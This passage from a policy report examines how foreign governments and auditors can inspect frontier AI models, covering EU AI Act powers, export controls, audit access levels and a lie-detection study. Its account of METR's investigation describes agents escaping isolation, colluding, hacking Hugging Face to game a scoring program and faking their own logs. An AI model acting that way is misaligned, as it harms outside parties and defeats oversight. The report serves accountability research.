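Britain's better argument is that a second tester finds things the first one misses. In the Lords debate, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the guardrails of both Fable and Mythos before launch. The minister confirmed the testing and did not dispute the finding. But extra testers can miss things too. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and several private groups had helped to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Amazon's researchers still found a new technique within days of release.

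Early access also helps Britain protect itself. The minister told the Lords that, after AISI tested the two models, the government worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise British companies and regulators on precautions. A summary from the US government might serve that purpose if it arrived in time and contained enough detail, but Britain would control neither the timing nor the detail. Based on the evidence from 2026, the US government has a fair case for a short, fixed head start on testing the most dangerous models, but a weak case for an open-ended veto over who else may test them.

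The same peer asked ministers to give AISI a statutory power to delay dangerous launches in the UK. The minister responded by defending sector-by-sector regulation. Such a power would have given Anthropic a reason to argue for British testers' access to Mythos 5.1, though it would not have forced the US government to release the model to them.

### What China's rules would let a foreign auditor see

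On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A British tester could therefore keep sending prompts to a Chinese company's servers. The draft is less restrictive on this point than Lutnick's letter, which barred foreigners from using the models at all.

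Technology that a company has already published would be exempt too. That matters because the best Chinese models have mostly come with open weights, and AISI and CAISI needed no help from Beijing to test Kimi K3. But new open releases would go through a simplified licensing procedure. If officials used it to hold back a powerful model, foreign testers would lose the deepest access they now have.

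Unpublished weights, however, may be subject to China's Export Control Law of 2020, which covers goods and technology that leave the country and controlled items that a Chinese company supplies to a foreign organisation or individual. The second part resembles the American deemed-export rule. If officials apply that definition to the new list, a foreign auditor would need the state's permission to examine a restricted model's weights, even in the developer's Beijing office. ChinaTalk reported that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance while the ministry prepares the final version.

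An auditor who also wanted records could be blocked by China's Data Security Law of 2021. Article 36 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Companies that disobey face fines of up to five million yuan in serious cases and can lose their business licences. The European AI Office can fine developers, so Beijing might well treat it as a law enforcement body. AISI has no such powers and might fall outside the article. A private audit firm might too, unless it was collecting evidence for a regulator.

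Even if Article 36 did not apply, a company would generally have to pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad. This category is based on the harm that a leak could do to national security or the public interest. A frontier developer's training logs and incident reports could plausibly qualify, and the company would have little incentive to test whether they do on a foreign auditor's behalf.

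## Can a government inspect a model built abroad?

A government can order a foreign developer to open its model to inspection, but it cannot send officials into the developer's country to enforce the order. If the company refuses, the government can act only against business and property within its jurisdiction. The European Union is the main test of how far this power extends. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are headquartered.

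### The steps of an investigation

An investigation normally starts with paperwork. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can require technical documentation, summaries of training data and other evidence of compliance, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Article 92 lets the AI Office examine the model itself if the documents aren't enough to determine whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from one of the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office must first consult a board of member-state representatives. It must also tell the company its reasons for wanting access, the deadline, and the fines that apply. Before making the request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

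If officials find a problem, *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask the company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can offer commitments during talks with the Commission. Christoph notes that the Commission can make these commitments legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

Under *Article 101*, the maximum fine for an intentional or negligent breach is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He gives a lower ceiling, 1% or €7.5 million, for withholding information or refusing access, but he appears to be mistaken. The Act's text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, lists both under the same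 3% ceiling as other breaches. A lower ceiling could have made it cheaper for a company to refuse access than to let inspectors find a serious breach.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission can ask questions and evaluate a model before it formally opens proceedings, so opening them mainly signals that a fine has become possible.

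Before opening proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. A company might challenge this power in court, because the Commission adopted the regulation under clauses of the Act that concern procedures for evaluations and fines.

### What the inspectors can demand

The Act mentions access through APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may ask for access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. Access may extend to every level that the company gives its own employees, and beyond.

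When the Commission demands access to a model, its decision must specify the tools, components and deadline, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. For example, an inspector who only wanted to know whether a public chatbot refused certain requests would have trouble justifying a demand for the model's weights.

The regulation also addresses companies that formally comply but obstruct the evaluation. The decision can set minimum connection speeds, which matters because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. The company may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

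The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging of what the inspectors do. A developer that could read the test questions in the logs might train the model to pass them, or work out what officials suspected. But a company can also use logs to spot a theft, or an accident like AISI's in July. The regulation allows the Commission to require this only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. It does not specify who should keep a record instead.

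### Choosing the experts

The AI Office will probably need outside help. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph warns that independent evaluators who can assess frontier models are even scarcer.

The Commission can appoint independent experts from a standing list, which it compiles after an open call, or through ordinary EU procurement. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly. The Commission named the panel's 60 experts in June (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most work in universities, and all have signed confidentiality declarations, according to the European Commission's page on the panel.

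When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, governance, management, staff and resources. It must also consider the expert's previous evaluations for the Commission, and any contracts with the company under examination or another AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. This flexibility is useful because many of the people who know frontier models best have worked with their developers, and a strict ban could exclude an evaluator such as METR because of that experience.

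A company that objects to an expert can send the Commission "reasoned observations", but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria, which cover expertise, independence from AI providers and the ability to work objectively. The regulation does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission decides.

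These grounds don't include an expert's closeness to a foreign government, which might well worry an American developer. The regulation sets no nationality rule, and being independent from AI providers doesn't make an expert independent from governments. The developer would have a better argument about security, since the Commission must check an expert's information-security arrangements before appointing them.

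### Making rules for foreigners and enforcing them abroad

International law distinguishes a state's power to make rules about foreign conduct from its power to enforce them. In the classic case, from 1926, a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight people died. Turkey arrested and prosecuted the French officer of the watch after the *Lotus* reached Constantinople. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled the following year that the prosecution broke no rule of international law. But the judges also said that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission, so Turkish police could not have gone to Marseille on their own authority to arrest the officer.

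The AI Act can apply to a Californian company on similar grounds, because the company has brought its product to Europe. The EU also claims some power over conduct that takes place entirely elsewhere. In a 2017 competition case against the chipmaker Intel, its Court of Justice accepted that EU law could apply to foreign conduct that would foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the EU.

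Enforcement is more limited. Articles 91 to 93 give officials no right to enter an office in San Francisco. The company has to supply the documents or the login, and it breaks EU law if it does not. States disagree about whether even this kind of order intrudes on the country where the material is kept. Under its own data protection law, the EU generally does not recognise foreign orders to hand over personal data unless a treaty supports them.

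Collecting a fine raises the same problem. The Commission, or a member state acting at its request, can collect from a company's property in the EU. American courts do not generally enforce other countries' fines, so neither could usually collect money held in a Californian bank.

### If the company leaves

In practice, the Commission's leverage therefore comes from the company's wish to keep selling in Europe. A company that earns more than 3% of its revenue there would lose more revenue by staying out of the market for a year than it would pay under the maximum fine.

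The Commission could still fine a company for offences committed before it left the EU market. It has five years from an offence to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation, even a request for information, restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. The Commission might struggle to collect the fine, because the company could take most of its money with it. The AI Office would also have little basis for demanding access to models that the company built after leaving.

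A withdrawal would hurt Europe too, as happened when Anthropic switched off its two newest models in June. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said the most important thing is to speed up work on European models so that the EU does not depend on American and Chinese ones (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Until those models exist, threatening to remove a leading American model also threatens the European businesses that use it.

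Nor would a withdrawal keep the company's agents out of European computers, as the Medicare case shows.

A company could also stay in Europe but hold back one model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. A law built around the EU market is hard to apply to a model that nobody offers there, so the AI Office may have the least power over models that developers consider too dangerous for wide release. Published weights pose a different problem, because a recall order can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

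### If the home state forbids compliance

A company may be unable to comply even if it is willing. Suppose the AI Office demanded the weights of an American model and the US Commerce Department sent the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received in June. The developer could be committing a crime in the United States if it handed over the weights, and could be fined in Europe if it refused. A Chinese developer could face the same choice under China's Data Security Law.

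A company may have to obey a foreign order even when the law at home forbids it. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that American courts could order the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale to produce evidence despite a French law against giving evidence to foreign courts. The EU has also put European companies under conflicting laws, by forbidding them since 1996 to comply with certain American sanctions laws.

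The Commission could avoid some of these conflicts by accepting less access, such as remote testing or a session at the developer's office under an American licence. If the US government refused that too, the Commission could drop the demand, restrict the model in Europe or fine the company for obeying US law. The company would argue that it had no real choice, and EU courts have not yet decided whether that is a defence under the AI Act. The Commission would take a considerable political risk by making an ally's export controls the test case.

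A restriction on the model would be easier to defend than a fine. The Commission could argue that it had no evidence the model was safe for Europeans, regardless of who was to blame for that. But the restriction would still need a legal basis in Article 93, and the United States would have kept European inspectors away from the weights.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents before its powers began. Officials said on 31 July that the talks were under way, and both companies had briefed them by then, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

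In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and copyright questions to about twenty companies. Some of the companies were Chinese. The Commission also sent guidance on how an external evaluation should work.

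On 14 October, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. In a speech that day, Virkkunen said the formal requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

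Accounts differ on when the Commission asked specifically about the incidents. Bloomberg's sources said it did so in October. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission sent the questions on Friday 6 November (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Her account is first-hand, and the October date may refer to the broader requests.

The November questions were about how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office as the Act requires, but that officials still did not have an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A duty to report can't fully solve this because, as she acknowledged, companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

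On 24 November, OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the Commission's requests for information, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This means it had not yet used Article 92 to demand access to either company's models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no further step on 6 December.

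A year-long inquiry would not be especially slow for the European Commission. Christoph looks at the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose rules for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but the early cases produced no fines in the first year. Frontier models change faster than that. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 within three months, so a year-long inquiry could easily end with findings about a model nobody uses any more.

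### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The companies may have a good defence, because the incidents happened during internal work and the AI Act exempts much research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Lawyers had anticipated this problem. In April 2025, Bertuzzi's *Applicability of EU's AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* listed how far the Act applies during development among the questions companies were struggling with.

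The narrow reading starts from the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. As reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before release. On this reading, the Commission can't punish a company under the Act for an experiment with an unreleased model, even if the experiment caused harm. The victims could still rely on other laws, such as those against computer misuse.

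The reason for the exemption is sensible. Researchers have to study dangerous abilities, and a company that needed regulators' approval for every experiment might run fewer safety tests.

A Commission official read the Act more widely, telling Punto Informatico that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this view, it would be odd for a law about large-scale AI risks to ignore a model that had escaped and was attacking other companies.

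The Act's wording gives this theory only limited support. The exemption ends when a company puts a model on the market. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity" (Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*), and an agent that breaks into someone else's server has not been supplied to anyone.

Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, and *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on medical AI, describes how easily laboratory work can become such testing. But the Act defines this testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape from a simulation doesn't fit that definition well.

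Bloomberg's sources outlined a better argument for the Commission, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. KultureGeek points out that Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks, including those from development. Providers must also notify the Commission while such a model is still in development, according to a European Commission page on its enforcement powers. These duties would make little sense if the law applied only after release.

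The companies could answer that Article 55 applies only to models that meet the Act's definition, which again raises the question of whether the model was on the market. The Commission has asked which models were involved, and the answer could therefore decide the case. If a model was already on sale in Europe when it broke out of a test, the exemption for unreleased models offers little protection. If the company released it later, the Commission could ask whether the risk assessment for the release properly considered the escape. The Commission's position is weakest for an experimental model that never went on sale anywhere.

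The companies' incident reports under the Act slightly help the Commission's case, because they suggest the companies thought the reporting duty might apply. But a cautious legal department would probably have advised reporting either way. The published wording favors the companies on purely experimental models and the Commission on models already on the European market. If the courts agreed with this reading, foreign regulators would have no power under the AI Act over some of developers' riskiest work.

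### The American objection

The case is politically awkward because the United States already accuses the EU of using technology law against American companies. On 24 July, a day after the EU fined Google €890 million, President Trump announced a trade investigation and said the United States was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). His administration planned to use Section 301, a trade law that lets it impose tariffs and other sanctions on countries whose trade practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. The US Trade Representative has separately threatened fees or restrictions on European services in response to EU digital policies, and named the French developer Mistral AI among the companies that benefit from access to the American market (Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms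 over digital tax*).

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the argument in more detail in a June report (ITIF, 2026). It says that European technology companies have long operated freely in the United States, while the EU burdens American ones with discriminatory rules that other countries then copy. The report recommended threatening a trade case to reach a negotiated solution. When Trump announced the investigation, ITIF supported it in *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026).

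These complaints were mainly about other laws. The lawmakers who asked Trump for an investigation in July targeted the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). Bloomberg says formal AI proceedings could raise tensions further.

The charge that the AI Act discriminates against American companies looks weak. Chinese companies also received the August requests, and Mistral has signed the same code of practice as OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the companies under scrutiny are American because most frontier developers are. The Commission must choose its cases carefully, though. Virkkunen says other companies have also had incidents. If only the two that disclosed the most face formal proceedings, their competitors may disclose less.

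The US government would have a stronger objection if the Commission asked for weights, because American officials would have no say in who handled them. The argument about copycat laws is also stronger here than in competition policy, because each additional government with employee-level access would make a leak more likely. Neither objection gives a company much reason to refuse to answer written questions about how many times its agents broke into other people's systems.

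Other countries are under similar pressure. In April, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told a congressional committee that he hoped for "outcomes" from South Korea, Australia and the EU on digital rules that affect American companies (The Korea Times, 2026). Even if Australia copied the AI Act word for word, a threat to close its market would worry a developer much less than the same threat from the EU, because the developer would lose far fewer customers. The threat would carry more weight if several other countries joined Australia in making it.

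## How much access does an auditor need?

The access an auditor needs depends on the question the audit is meant to answer and on how much the auditor is willing to take the company's word for. To measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, an auditor only needs to be able to send it some. Finding out whether managers ignored a warning requires reading the company's records or talking to its staff, and even a complete copy of the model's weights would not help.

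### From outputs to staff

The shallowest level is black-box access, usually through an API. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every audit should include at least this much, because it gives concrete evidence about the system and lets auditors test situations that have not yet come up. An auditor who gets the model to write working malware has shown that it can, but a failed attempt shows much less, because a better prompt might have succeeded. The auditor also can't tell from outputs whether the company provided the same model that it gives customers.

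Output probabilities show an auditor more than the model's replies alone. A language model writes its reply in small pieces, calculating at each step how likely every possible next piece is. Suppose it refuses a dangerous request but gave a 5% probability to an opening that would have led to a full answer. A user who kept asking would get that answer about one time in twenty. An auditor with the probabilities can see this after a single query, but can't see what inside the model produced the 5%.

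Between the input and the output, a model passes numbers called activations through a series of layers. An auditor who can record them can train a small separate program, called a probe, to recognise patterns that accompany behaviour such as lying. The probe may then flag a false statement that sounds plausible. But its accuracy depends on the examples it was trained on, and the auditor still sees only what happens on the inputs they tried.

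An auditor with the weights can run the model on independent hardware, where the developer can't watch the tests. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to remove its safeguards, as someone who stole the weights might, or to bring out an ability that ordinary prompts missed. A developer can provide some of the same evidence while keeping the weights, by fine-tuning the model on its own servers at the auditor's request or by letting the auditor test a version without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues think auditors need such versions to estimate the worst case. But an auditor can't learn about the company's other models from one model's weights.

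Training data can help explain where a model's behaviour came from. It can also show that test questions were among the training examples, in which case a good score means little. An auditor still has to test the model to find out what it learned from the data.

Logs record what the company's models did and how its staff trained and tested them. An auditor needs these logs to reconstruct a past incident, and records of computing use can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned. However, an auditor will find it difficult to know whether the logs are complete and genuine.

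Risk assessments, release checklists and meeting notes show what managers wrote down when they approved a model, which may not be everything they knew. Interviews help an auditor find out whether staff follow the written procedure, but are limited to what those staff know.

Researchers have debated how much access an audit needs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that rigorous audits require more than querying a system and observing its outputs. Cen and Alur call such black-box access a minimum and leave open when auditors need more, which is compatible with that view. A regulator can't tell from either position how much each further level of access would add to an audit.

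### Measuring what access is worth

In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure how much access an auditor needs in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They replaced the human auditor with a probe, which received whatever the auditor could see and returned a verdict. They varied how deep into the model the probe had access, how many queries it could use, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had. The number of parameters stood in for the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times, with different data and random starting points.

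One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, which are programs that answer yes or no, and defined the fairness gap of each as:

fairness gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

If a lender's classifier approved 60% of one group and 45% of the other, its gap would be 0.15. The probe had between 500 and 200,000 parameters and used between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Its error was the average distance between its estimate and the true gap. Larger probes reduced this error by 0.02 to 0.10. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs, so an auditor measuring something like it mainly needs enough outputs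 and can use more queries in place of deeper access.

Another task was to catch a developer who cheats by sometimes answering a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained 1,500 more small classifiers for this test. They chose substitutes that reversed the classifier's answer but came from similar inputs and carried similar confidence. The probe had between 500 and 100,000 parameters and got between 1 and 1,400 queries per classifier. Its score, AUROC, is the chance that it rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

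A probe given only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because those answers contained no evidence of cheating. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe was also given the raw number behind each answer, by 0.06 with the layer nearest the output, by almost nothing with the middle layer, and by 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. The layer nearest the input may keep traces of the real question that later layers have lost. More queries helped, up to about 100 per classifier, but only when the probe had more than the answers.

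The access an auditor needs also depends on how careful the cheat is. When the researchers tried a cruder substitute, the nearest input with the opposite answer, the raw number alone allowed near-perfect detection. This matters to a foreign tester using an API, who has to trust that the answers come from the right model.

The last task was to detect lies by four language models with published weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of weights). In the transcripts, which came from the public dataset Liars' Bench, a user asked whether a simple statement was true. In some cases, the model had also received a separate instruction to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not this instruction. The probe was trained on 100 to 3,000 transcripts and had about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters.

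Here, queries could partly replace access. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the score by about 0.17 for probes without activations and by about 0.06 for probes with them. The first layer of activations, the one nearest the output, added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035. The average scores for the largest probes show how much the trade depended on the model:

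| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text and probabilities only | 100 transcripts, plus one layer of activations | 3,000 transcripts, plus one layer of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor who couldn't get activations could make up for it with more transcripts when auditing Mistral, but not Qwen. Goyal and colleagues conclude that an access rule based on one model may be wrong for another.

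The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new ones. In one test, a user with a harmful purpose asked a multiple-choice question and the model picked a wrong answer to withhold the right one. Even with the most data and access, probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Extra transcripts tended to make probes with activations slightly worse on new lies, perhaps because the probes learned the quirks of one kind of lie too well. A regulator that demanded activations could therefore get excellent results on familiar lies and still miss the kinds it was worried about.

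These numbers can't be used to calculate trade-offs in a real audit. The small classifiers took five numbers as input, whereas frontier models can work on a task for hours or days. The probes used fixed sets of queries, while a human tester changes approach after an interesting answer. The researchers also knew which replies were lies, but real auditors often lack labelled examples. A better-designed probe might do more with the same access.

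The experiment also left out weights, training data, logs and documents. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise that bears on weights and training data, in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with access to both found the objective, while a team with API access did not. This supports giving auditors deeper access, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered, because the successful team had both.

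### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues ask how much confidence a given package of access can support. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The packages include access to chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors get | What they might conclude | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions, with output probabilities, chains of thought and filters that can be switched off; some documents and interviews | They found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only expert prompting brings out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
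| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, computing records, safety documents, interviews across departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rule | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Internals of all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception through compromised monitoring equipment or collusion |
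| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | The company is keeping an agreement, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be practical by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with significant investment.

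The cost estimates are rough, but they suggest that even AAL-2 audits are too expensive for many governments. Australia's AI Safety Institute has about A$7.5 million a year, which would pay for only a handful of these audits if it did nothing else.

Audits at the lower two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive. This makes them less useful across borders. An American agency may accept a company's statement because it can punish the company for lying. A ministry abroad has less power to do so, and might want AAL-2 evidence where the American agency would accept an AAL-1 audit.

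The scheme also relies on auditors knowing what to do with deeper access, and the lie-detection results suggest they sometimes won't. An AAL-3 auditor could see everything inside a model and still be unable to tell whether it was deceiving people in a way nobody had studied. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-3 auditors to research model internals extensively, but access alone won't ensure that this research succeeds.

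### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows what an outside team can learn from logs without using the model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms in detail. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings.

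The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the company's remedies would work. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report.

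OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not query the main model, an internal research prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The company said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

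The logs still showed that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had found a way to share a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks in a cyber test and were looking for ways to fool the scoring program. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. A tester sending prompts to a finished product would have had almost no chance of discovering this.

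The findings also depended on getting enough of the logs. By the end of the first visit, which both sides had expected to be the only one, OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts. The investigators later traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied a much fuller set, and in a new check, 99 of 100 random messages matched agents in that set.

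The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had successfully faked records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked entries. All the fakes they found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor who relies on logs therefore has to check for tampering by the models as well as by the company.

Computing power mattered more here than in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read them, using about $400,000 in free credits. Sol made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. It was also an awkward choice because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol, and METR acknowledges that it could have misled the investigators without their noticing. A foreign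 auditor might prefer to use a different company's model, but OpenAI would have to let a competitor's product read its logs.

Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, called the result "not exactly a complete study". The magazine made a similar complaint in November, when OpenAI announced new assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four groups that evaluate or study AI models. Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons and will choose which staff Apollo meets. Transluce will have access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. In October, METR had described ideal access as close to what an employee studying the same questions would have, including access to training code.

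The complaint is stronger against some findings than others. The evidence of faked records holds no matter who chose the questions. But if assessors find nothing wrong, there may still be a problem in whatever the company held back. The relationship between assessor and company can also influence a report's tone. METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

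### Matching access to the question

A foreign government that asks for no more access than its question requires gives the company and the home state less reason to refuse. For some typical questions, the minimum would probably be:

| Question from abroad | Least access likely to answer it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Can the public product help someone carry out a cyberattack? | Outputs through an API | Failed attempts don't prove that it can't |
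| Does it treat two groups of our citizens differently? | Outputs, with many queries | The test cases may not resemble real use |
| How dangerous would a stolen copy be? | A version without safeguards, with fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Better fine-tuning might bring out more |
| Is our ministry using the model that the auditors tested? | Output probabilities from both, and perhaps activations | A careful substitution may still escape notice |
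| Does the model deceive its users? | Outputs and activations | Probes can miss unfamiliar lies |
| Did the company's agents break into computers here? | Logs, with a check that they are complete | Agents may have altered the records |
| Did the company follow its own release rules? | Documents, samples of logs and interviews | Auditors see only part of the company |
| Why did the model learn to behave this way? | Training data and code, and use of the model | Researchers may still not find the cause |
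| Is the company training a model in secret? | Records of all computing use, checked against the hardware | The strongest checks are not yet practical |

An auditor can answer most of these questions without holding the weights, the part of a system that American export rules most clearly cover. After the Medicare breach, Australia needed to know what OpenAI's agent had done, and the company's logs were the best evidence. An Australian inspector could have read them in San Francisco without seeing the weights or using the model.

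Logs contain secrets too, including customers' data and clues to how a company trains its models. A Chinese developer might need official approval before sending them abroad. But a request for the records of one incident is much narrower than a request for the model. Complete logs could be enough to answer most of the European Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission can also demand the models, but it would need them only to test whether they would repeat the behavior.

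## How can an audit protect trade secrets?

Special hardware lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights, and lets the developer host the test without seeing the questions. Cryptography can also hide the weights, but it is slower. These methods do much less to protect logs, training records and interviews, which are the evidence that Australia and the European Commission needed after the summer's incidents. To protect these, companies rely on contracts that limit what auditors may see and publish. Those contracts became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026.

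### What companies fear losing

Weights are a developer's most valuable secret, but in some ways the easiest to guard. They make up a very large file, so the developer can keep them on its own servers and watch for anyone copying them. A training method can be harder to protect because it may fit in a sentence. An auditor who learns that a certain kind of practice problem makes a model much better at programming can't unlearn it. Companies also guard unreleased results, such as the test scores of a model still in training, because competitors could learn from them how far ahead the company is and which approaches are working.

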